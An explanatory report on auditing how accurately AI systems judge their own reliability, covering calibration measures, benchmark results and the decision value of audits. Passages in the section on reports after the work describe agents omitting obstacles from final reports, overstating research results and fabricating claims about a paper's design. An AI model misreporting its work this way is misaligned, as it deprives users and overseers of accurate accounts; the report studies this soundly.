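# Whether auditing an AI system's self-assessed reliability benefits the people who rely on it

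## What is being audited when only an AI's confidence is checked?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and also indicate how far to rely on the answer. The indication may be a percentage, a word like "probably", or a refusal to answer. Each of these is a self-assessment, which is anything an AI system says or signals about how reliable its own answer is or what it cannot do. A stated confidence is a self-assessment that gives the probability that the answer is right, either as a number or as a word that stands for one.

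A confidence audit tests whether an AI system's assessments of its own reliability are accurate. The auditor collects the system's answers and its confidence in each, finds out which answers were right, and compares the confidence with the results. The audit does not correct the answers, so users still get the same wrong ones. Any benefit to them must come from judging better when to rely on the system.

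### Where the confidence comes from

Some self-assessments never appear on the user's screen. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option can measure the model's confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took this measure from GPT-4o and three open models on 1,000 factual questions. P(True) is the probability that the model answers "yes" when it is shown its own answer in a fresh chat and asked whether it is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model is asked whether it knows the answer before it has given one. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cautions that neither figure is a probability of being correct until someone has adjusted it against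 graded answers.

Outsiders often cannot see these numbers, because companies that sell access to their models usually withhold token probabilities (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*). An outside auditor can instead ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, which gets expensive, or simply ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Kumaran and colleagues also asked models directly, showing each one its earlier answer and having it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

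People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage and mostly get hedged answers, so an auditor has to turn the hedges into numbers before scoring them. Tao and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, then trained a small model to reproduce the ratings. Only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings fell within one standard deviation of the average that the most careful raters gave for that level of confidence. A number derived from "I think it might be" is therefore rough, and it measures how confident the sentence sounds to a reader, which may differ from anything inside the chatbot.

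A refusal to answer need not signal doubt, even though it looks like the plainest form of self-assessment. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a scoring rule under which answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which ought to make an unsure model decline more often, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. In larger models, however, Kumaran and colleagues found that abstention did follow confidence. When they artificially raised or lowered the internal confidence signal in one model, Gemma 3 27B, abstention fell or rose to match. They left out a fifth model, which declined only 4% of the time. An auditor can't assume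 that either pattern will hold for a new system.

A system can also predict whether it will succeed at a task it has not started. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. For longer tasks, the estimate can come at several points. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a software repair that failed. AI agents built on a single model put its chance of success at 72% before any work began, 78% midway and 92% after seeing the finished code. An agent told to look for bugs still put it at 85%.

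These signals can disagree even within one model. For exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability. In English, the two gaps were about equal. An audit of token probabilities is thus poor evidence about the percentages that a user reads, and an auditor working on users' behalf should test the signal that reaches them.

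### Grading some answers and leaving the rest

To check whether answers an AI gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, an auditor must know which answers were right. It therefore seems odd to audit the AI's confidence rather than give users the right answers.

The way out is that the answers the auditor grades and the answers people rely on are different answers. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, treat the raw material of such a test as pairs, each consisting of a prediction and what turned out to be true. An auditor can get those pairs from exam questions with known solutions, or by paying experts to grade a sample of real use. Users meanwhile ask about things that nobody has graded and in most cases nobody will. (Some methods look for faults in confidence without any graded answers, but they test less.)

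Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and an auditor grades 1,000 of them, finding 650 right. By the reasoning in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), those grades alone establish only that between 650 and 9,650 of the 10,000 are right, since the other 9,000 could all be wrong or all be right. If the auditor drew the 1,000 at random, they can estimate that about 65% of all the answers are right, with a known margin of error. They can also estimate other rates from the sample, such as how often answers with 90% confidence turn out to be right, but they still can't tell whether any particular ungraded answer is right.

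Even the rate applies only to questions like those in the sample. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined four models that recommend items from a catalogue and rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. All four rated their confidence too low on a catalogue of films and too high on a catalogue of toys. An auditor who graded only the film recommendations would have advised people to trust the ratings more, which would have misled anyone buying toys.

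### A worked example

The standard way of scoring confidence comes from weather forecasting, where every forecast can soon be checked against the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for probability forecasts that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. He also included a table for 85 rain forecasts, comparing the forecast probability with how often it rained. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid gave the definition of a well-calibrated forecaster that people still use, under which 30% of the events the forecaster assigns a 30% probability happen in the long run.

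Take an AI system that answers 1,000 questions and uses only two levels of confidence. An auditor grades all 1,000 and gets this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| 60% | 400 | 200 | 50% |

This is a calibration table, a list of the accuracy observed at each level of stated confidence. Calibration is the match between its first column and its last. Here the match is poor, and the system is overconfident at both levels. To put one number on the mismatch, auditors commonly use the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by how often the system uses each level:

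ECE = 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.75) + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

So the stated confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average.

The table also shows, in the system's favour, that its 90% answers are right more often than its 60% answers. This is a sign of resolution, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Resolution can be good even when calibration is bad. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The calibration is terrible, but anyone who noticed the pattern could identify every mistake.

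One common measure of resolution is the AUC ("area under the curve"). *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the right answer has the higher confidence in about 40% of such pairs and the two tie in 47%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.63, which is somewhat better than chance.

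The Brier score measures calibration and resolution together. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are double the modern ones. In the example, each of the 450 right answers at 90% contributes 0.01 and each of the 150 wrong ones contributes 0.81. At 60%, each right answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 230, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a score of 0.23.

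Murphy's three parts explain where the 0.23 comes from. The system is right on 650 of the 1,000 questions, or 65%, and the parts are:

- Reliability = 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.75)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.0175
- Resolution = 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.65)² + 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.65)² = 0.015
- Uncertainty = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275

The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty: 0.0175 − 0.015 + 0.2275 = 0.23.

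The name "reliability" is confusing because this part of the score is a penalty, so a perfectly calibrated system has a reliability of zero. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains reliability as the amount by which the score would fall if someone recalibrated the system by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Resolution is the credit for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty is the score a system would get by attaching its overall accuracy, here 65%, to every answer. It depends only on how often the answers are right, so changing the confidence can't reduce it.

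Setting the original numbers beside two alternatives shows what each measure picks up.

| Confidence attached to the same 1,000 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, the original | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 75% and 50%, after recalibration | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

By the Brier score, the original numbers are slightly worse than putting 65% on everything, since the overconfidence costs more than the sorting earns. And the ECE is zero in both of the lower rows, although a user who sees 65% every time has no way to tell a safer answer from a riskier one. Gopalan and Hu make the same point in general terms: a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated. An auditor who reports only the ECE can't tell these cases apart. (How much the difference matters to a given user depends on what that user stands to gain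 or lose.)

Tao and colleagues count a refusal as zero confidence when they compute the AUC and leave it out when they compute the ECE. Treating refusals differently could change the result considerably for a system that often declines to answer.

### A verdict, a table or a repair

After grading a system, the auditor can pass or fail it by setting a limit, and the verdict depends on the limit chosen. The example system passes if the limit is an ECE of 0.15 and fails if it is 0.10. A user couldn't learn from either verdict that "90%" means 75%. A pass can also hide a serious fault. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But all its errors fall on questions where it confuses minutes with hours, and users who ask such questions always get a wrong answer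 with 80% confidence.

Publishing the calibration table helps users because someone who has seen it can read the example system's "90%" as 75%. Dawid mentions this kind of adjustment as a common suggestion in weather forecasting, where a person who knows that it rains on only 20% of a forecaster's "30%" days might do best to assume 20%. But users can only adjust this way if they find the table, understand it and remember it when they make a decision.

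The developer can build the recalibration into the product, so that the screen shows 75% where it used to show 90%. This has roughly the same effect on calibration as the table and requires no work from the user, but it adds no resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing on forecast verification, explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a near-textbook example. GPT-4.1 made 554 decisions in a placement task with an average confidence of 97% and got 53% of them right. Rescaling the model's probabilities with a single fitted number lowered the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16, while the AUC went from 0.64 to 0.62, a change well within chance.

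Further training changes the model itself and can also improve how well its confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a training method called CalibSFT raised the AUC of token-probability confidence from 0.84 to 0.88 on questions like those used in training.

Developers still have to decide whether a repair is good enough to release. Dey and colleagues separate making a repair, deciding whether to adopt it and auditing the remaining errors, and they use a different set of questions for each, so that nobody judges a repair on the data used to make it. In the example of the confused minutes and hours, suppose the system had originally given every answer a confidence of 0.9. Correcting this to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Changing that one number again can't lower the score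 further, because the time questions would still have the same confidence as all the others. In the experiments by Dey and colleagues, some repairs also made the confidence more accurate without improving decisions about which answers to send for review.

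## How well do AI systems know their own limits?

A confidence audit can find errors only if AI systems misjudge their own reliability. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that most do, usually by overrating it. The size of the error varies widely between models and tasks, and two equally accurate systems can differ greatly in how well they judge their own accuracy.

### Confidence in factual answers

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 new multiple-choice questions, which the researchers kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer. Some questions need spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, and some ask for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter are about things a model cannot know, such as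 the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The ECE ranged from 0.07 for GPT-5 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. It was right 76% of the time, and stating 76% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.18, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.37, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy, 55%, as its confidence in every answer. Separating right answers from wrong ones is easier on this test than in ordinary use because a model earns credit just for stating 25% confidence on the questions that nobody could answer.

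Larger models generally did better, and each release of Claude Opus from 4.1 to 4.6 improved on the one before. But Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, came last. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, though one volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people and 18 models released up to 2025. Most of the models scored well below the people on metacognition, a measure that includes calibration on hard academic questions.

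Calibration looks much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be at the limit of academic knowledge. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and its root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the gaps between confidence and accuracy and gives large gaps more weight. When the exam came out, models got under 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026 the leading entry had reached 54.8% with an error of 39. The second and third entries had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. The leaderboard gives an accuracy but no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, a newer Anthropic model.

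The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Its makers kept a question only if several leading models had failed it, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. Errors in the answer key also inflate measured overconfidence, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is marked wrong. According to an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

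More recently, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. One version of the folder held only the documents that contained the answer, and the other also held many irrelevant ones.

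With the irrelevant documents present, Fable 5 got 78% of its answers right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 79%, so a test of accuracy alone would have rated them as equals. Their stated confidence was very different. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 81% of those were right. Fable 5 gave 81 answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 89% of those were right. It gave another 37 a lower confidence, and 62% of those were right. Someone relying on Fable 5 could therefore have used its confidence to pick out the answers most in need of checking, while GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence gave almost no help with that.

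| Model | Test | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (standard setting) | ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 200, three runs | 77% | 0.07 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | same | same | 76% | 0.07 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | same | same | 83% | 0.09 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | same | same | 55% | 0.34 | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sánchez, irrelevant documents present | 41, three runs | 78% | about 0.10 | about 0.70 |
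| GPT-5.6 Sol | same | same | 79% | about 0.19 | about 0.57 |

The last two rows are rough because they come from the accuracy Sánchez gives for each of four broad confidence bands. Both models are also probably better calibrated than the table suggests, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong over how they were written, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of 80 or more, and a provisional regrading cut that share to about 50%. Every confidence audit runs this risk, because each right answer the grader rejects makes the system look more overconfident.

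Figures for newer models often measure something other than whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in OpenAI's internal test, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its testing, does not always explain properly how the evaluations worked. Even a well-documented hallucination rate would show only how often GPT-6 Astra makes false statements, not whether it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% confident. The rate would be even less informative about the confidence stated by GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

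### What a choice to delegate reveals

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it might only be imitating the way people talk about being sure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested models without asking them to state their confidence. In the delegate game, a model first answers a set of questions alone, to establish which ones it can get right. It then sees a made-up record of a teammate's performance on similar questions. For each question in the game itself, the model either answers or hands over to the teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many right answers as possible. A model with a usable sense of its own chances should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

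A model might also hand over questions simply because they look hard. Ackerman controlled for such surface cues, including a question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and, where possible, for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The questions came from a graduate-level science test and a test of obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

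With the surface cues removed, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they had got right before, but the link was weak. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, on a scale where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed the link on all four sets of questions. Newer models did somewhat better. Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own record did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models handed over questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those.

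The game measures choices, so it doesn't prove that the same cues drive stated percentages. If they do, a model's "60%" partly reflects how hard the question looks, which is useful only if questions that look hard are hard for that model.

Some of the weakness has other causes. Several models tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering. Models also changed nearly 30% of their answers between the first test and the game, so the first test only imperfectly predicted what they would get right later. Whatever the causes, only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the team's accuracy above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

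### Separating self-assessment from skill

When a model's confidence does not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the cause may be poor self-assessment or limited knowledge of the task. The AUC does not distinguish between these causes. Servajean and Servajean separate them for tasks with two possible answers, using signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception.

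The method starts with skill, d′, the distance between the two categories as the model perceives them. For a task of spotting sentences with a missing "the", it is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model reports a missing word when one is missing, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports one when none is. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A second quantity, meta-d′, is the skill an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information the model had when it answered, and lower values mean they reflect only part of it.

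Servajean and Servajean asked three models to classify 20,000 sentences as positive or negative, tell speech from writing in 10,000 sentences, and spot the missing "the" in 10,000 sentences. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| AUC (M-ratio in brackets) | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 (0.86) | 0.73 (0.87) | 0.77 (0.83) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.80 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.65) | 0.57 (0.71) |
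| Mistral Medium | 0.85 (0.90) | 0.67 (0.77) | 0.55 (0.69) |

GPT-5's AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, while its M-ratio hardly changes. The fall therefore comes from the second task being harder, and training GPT-5 to judge itself better could recover only a little of it. Developers need the M-ratio to decide what to fix, but users need the AUC because it measures how well a model's confidence picks out errors, whatever the reason. For example, Mistral Medium's confidence about missing words is nearly useless for this purpose.

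These results are more favourable to the models than Ackerman's, at least partly because the studies were designed differently. In this work, the models rated simple judgements they had just made, and they got credit for any surface cue that improved a rating. Ackerman's models had to decide before answering, and the analysis gave them no credit for such cues. Users have no reason to care which kind of information makes a model's confidence accurate, as long as it stays accurate on the next question.

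### Agents' forecasts of their own success

People deciding whether to give an agent a long task need its forecast of whether it will succeed before it starts. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its chances on programming tasks, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

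Kaddour and colleagues found larger gaps in software repair, where some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. In their example of a failed repair, the estimated chance of success rose as the work went on. More generally, forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished code, although the difference was not always clear. This is surprising because the reviewer has more information. One possible explanation is that an agent reviewing code finds it plausible for the same reasons that led an agent to write it. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

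The gap between predicted and actual success could close without any improvement in self-assessment. If an agent keeps forecasting a 77% success rate while its actual rate rises from 22% to 77%, the forecast becomes exactly right without having changed. An old measurement is therefore weak evidence about a newer agent, and an agent that predicts its success well on easy repairs may not do so on harder ones.

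### Reports after the work

An agent's final report is also a self-assessment, since it describes what the agent managed to do and what got in its way. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Such a report gives no confidence percentage for users to discount, and they will naturally assume that nothing went wrong if it mentions no problems. An auditor can test for omissions by removing a file that the task needs and checking whether the report mentions it.

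Reports can also exaggerate what the agent achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results.

Sound and unsound statements can look alike within one report. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez prepare the paper on buried documents, it provided accurate tables of results but also made three unsupported claims about the paper's design, including that the paper had no test of long chains of look-ups. It presented all of this in much the same tone. Sánchez detected the problem by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account of the design, and Fable 5 admitted the fabrications after Sánchez had checked the source documents. This single incident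 doesn't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows why one confidence figure for a whole report may be of little use, since a reader would need to know which statements it covers.

### Why models overstate their confidence

Most tests of AI systems give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting doubt. With a 30% chance, for example, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this grading is a main reason models keep producing confident falsehoods, because developers train and select models to do well on such tests.

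Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it must answer from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, although a test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

Penalizing wrong answers changes a model's incentive to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks state a threshold of this kind in their instructions. However, telling an already trained model the rule may have little effect, because the small models in Moon's experiment barely responded when the threshold changed.

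Rewarding right answers explains why models guess, but a model could still label its guesses as guesses. When training rewards only the answer, the stated confidence does not affect the reward. A model that is right 70% of the time earns the same reward whether it states 70% or 100%. Subtracting the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence, from the reward changes this. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for stating 70%, which is the lowest penalty the model can expect.

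This reward can correct overconfidence without teaching a model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Stating 70% confidence in every answer already lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.21, and lowering it further requires some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Gains in telling good answers from bad can be modest, as they were with the training method CalibSFT. The timing of a model's confidence statement also limits what training can achieve. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a statement made before the model reasons can draw only on the question, while one made afterwards can also draw on the reasoning and the answer.

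Training on human ratings, which developers use to make chatbots helpful, may add to overconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work in which this training distorted models' internal probabilities. Comparisons between finished models don't settle how much it matters. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested older models and found that Qwen-QwQ-32B, which had no such training, was better calibrated than two small Llama models that had it, but the Qwen model was also four times their size.

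### Does good calibration carry over to other tasks?

AI systems that are well calibrated on one test are often poorly calibrated on another. On the private questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.07. On Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026, it answered 34% of questions correctly and had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.46. The two measures differ, but no gap can exceed 1, so squaring a gap never makes it larger, and the ECE must be at least the square of the root-mean-square error. Claude's ECE on Humanity's Last Exam was therefore at least 0.21, three times its ECE on the private questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 0.09 on the private questions and at least 0.25 on Humanity's Last Exam.

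Older results suggest why. Chhikara asked GPT-4o three sets of factual questions:

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard) | 4,326 | 35% | 0.45 |
| FaVIQ (moderate) | 2,922 | 56% | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA (easy) | 1,000 | 90% | 0.07 |

The calibration error shrinks as the questions get easier, which happens when a model's confidence changes less than its accuracy. Making the questions multiple-choice has a similar effect. When Chhikara gave GPT-4o the right answer to each SimpleQA question alongside three wrong ones, the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04, so the model's confidence was about right for the easier task. Accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, which is enough to account for nearly all of the fall in ECE.

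An audit that uses only easy questions can even rank two systems' calibration in the wrong order. Sánchez also gave models a short quiz on reading charts, with 102 answers from each. GPT-5.6 Sol was 98% confident on average and 97% right, so its calibration looked almost perfect. Fable 5 was also 97% right but only 89% confident, so it looked too cautious. On the financial questions, with no irrelevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol was again about 98% confident but only 83% right, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated on answers it gave with 90% confidence or more. An auditor who had used only the chart quiz would have recommended the wrong model to people who wanted reliable confidence estimates for document searches.

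A model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones may transfer somewhat better between tasks. In the signal-detection tests, the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did not differ significantly between the three tasks, although Mistral Medium's fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Even when the M-ratio is steady, the same stated confidence can correspond to a different accuracy on a new task, so an auditor has to grade answers from the kind of work users will bring. Where that is impossible, it is safer to assume that a model tested on easy questions will be overconfident on hard ones.

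## What is a confidence audit worth to someone who acts on the numbers?

Overstated confidence costs users something only if it leads them to act differently than accurate numbers would have. Decision theory gives a way to calculate that cost, and with it the value of an audit, for a user who reasons correctly. (Real people often respond less neatly.)

### When acting on an answer pays

Take a programmer who asks an AI system how to fix faults in a program. A fix that works saves 10 minutes. One that fails costs 40 minutes of hunting for what went wrong, and ignoring the answer costs nothing. If 10 minutes counts as one unit, acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses L, which here is 4. When the answer has probability p of being right, the expected payoff from acting is

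p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is more than L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the user's decision threshold. Acting on an answer is worthwhile if its probability of being right is above that threshold. The programmer's threshold is 4/5, or 80%. It would be 50% for someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, and 99% for someone who loses 99 times as much.

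The threshold can also be very low when failing to act is the much worse mistake. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person for whom carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

### What wrong numbers cost

The example system from the first section was right on 450 of the 600 answers it gave with 90% confidence, and on 200 of the 400 it gave with 60% confidence. Suppose its next 1,000 answers follow the same pattern.

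A programmer who takes the confidence at face value acts on the 600 answers marked 90% and ignores the rest. If the 90% were accurate, this would gain 600 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 4) = 300 units. Instead, the programmer gains 450 units from the right answers and loses 150 × 4 = 600 from the wrong ones, ending at −150. A programmer who has seen the calibration table knows that only 75% of these answers are right, below the 80% needed to break even, so acts on none of them and ends at 0. The audit is therefore worth 150 units, or 25 hours of work, although it changes none of the answers.

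Users with other stakes get different results from the same system:

| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Decision threshold | Payoff at face value | Payoff with the calibration table | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 230 | 270 | 40 |
| 2 | 67% | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | −150 | 0 | 150 |
| 8 | 89% | −750 | 0 | 750 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With L = 2, the user should act on the "90%" answers whether they are right 90% or 75% of the time, and should ignore the "60%" answers either way. With L = 1, the user acts on every answer. The "60%" answers are actually right only half the time, but acting on them at these stakes breaks even, so the user can't do better by ignoring them. With L = 10, the user ignores every answer even when taking the stated confidence at face value, and the audit only confirms that choice.

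So the audit has value only where it moves a probability across the user's threshold. When it does, the value per answer is (1 + L) times the distance between the threshold and the observed accuracy. For the programmer this is 5 × (0.80 − 0.75) = 0.25 units, or 150 units over 600 answers. The formula doesn't include the stated confidence, so any figure above the threshold leads to the same loss, whether it is 81% or 99%.

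An audit can also lead people to use more of a system's answers. If the system's stated confidence is 70% but it is right 85% of the time, the programmer ignores answers that would have gained 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 units each on average.

The ECE is therefore a poor guide to what a particular user loses. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecast that gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group of days and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.2, worse than the example system's 0.13. But someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecast would never change what they do.

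The ECE does limit the damage. Gopalan and Hu prove in their survey that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, someone who takes the numbers at face value loses at most twice the ECE per decision. The programmer's payoffs run from −4 to 1, so the limit is five times larger, at 2 × 0.13 × 5 = 1.3 units per answer. The actual loss is 0.15. The limit offers little protection to users with a great deal at stake. If a system reports 99.5% confidence and is right 98.5% of the time, its ECE is only 0.01. But a user who gains 1 unit from each right answer and loses 99 from each wrong one would act on every answer and lose half a unit each time, on average.

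The same arithmetic applies to real results from Sánchez's test of document search, where 81% of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave with at least 90% confidence were right, compared with 89% for Claude Fable 5. A user with L = 6, whose threshold is about 86%, would have lost about 36 units by acting on all 118 of GPT-5.6 Sol's high-confidence answers, and an audit would have prevented the loss. The same user would have gained about 18 units by acting on Fable 5's 81 high-confidence answers, with or without an audit. But the automatic grader rejected some right answers, and if GPT-5.6 Sol's true accuracy was above 86%, a user who believed the audit would have turned down answers that were worth acting on.

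### Why free information doesn't hurt a rational user

The 150 units measure the audit's value once its result is known. A user deciding whether to read an audit doesn't know the result yet, and might wonder whether reading it could make things worse.

A confidence audit can't be expected to leave a rational user who acts alone worse off. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that making a free observation before choosing never lowers a rational person's expected payoff. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Without the observation, the user works out what each action would yield on average over all the possible findings, and picks the best action. With it, the user picks the best action for each finding and then averages the results. The second figure can't be lower, because the user can always pick the same action whatever the finding.

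Suppose the programmer thinks it equally likely that the "90%" answers are right 90% of the time and that they are right 75% of the time. Acting on an answer gains 0.5 units on average in the first case and loses 0.25 in the second. Without an audit, acting is still better than ignoring the answers, with an expected gain of 0.125 units. An audit would let the programmer act only in the first case, raising the expected gain to 0.25. The audit's expected value is therefore 0.125 units per answer, or 75 units over 600 answers. It is worth nothing to the user with L = 2, who gains on average by acting in either case.

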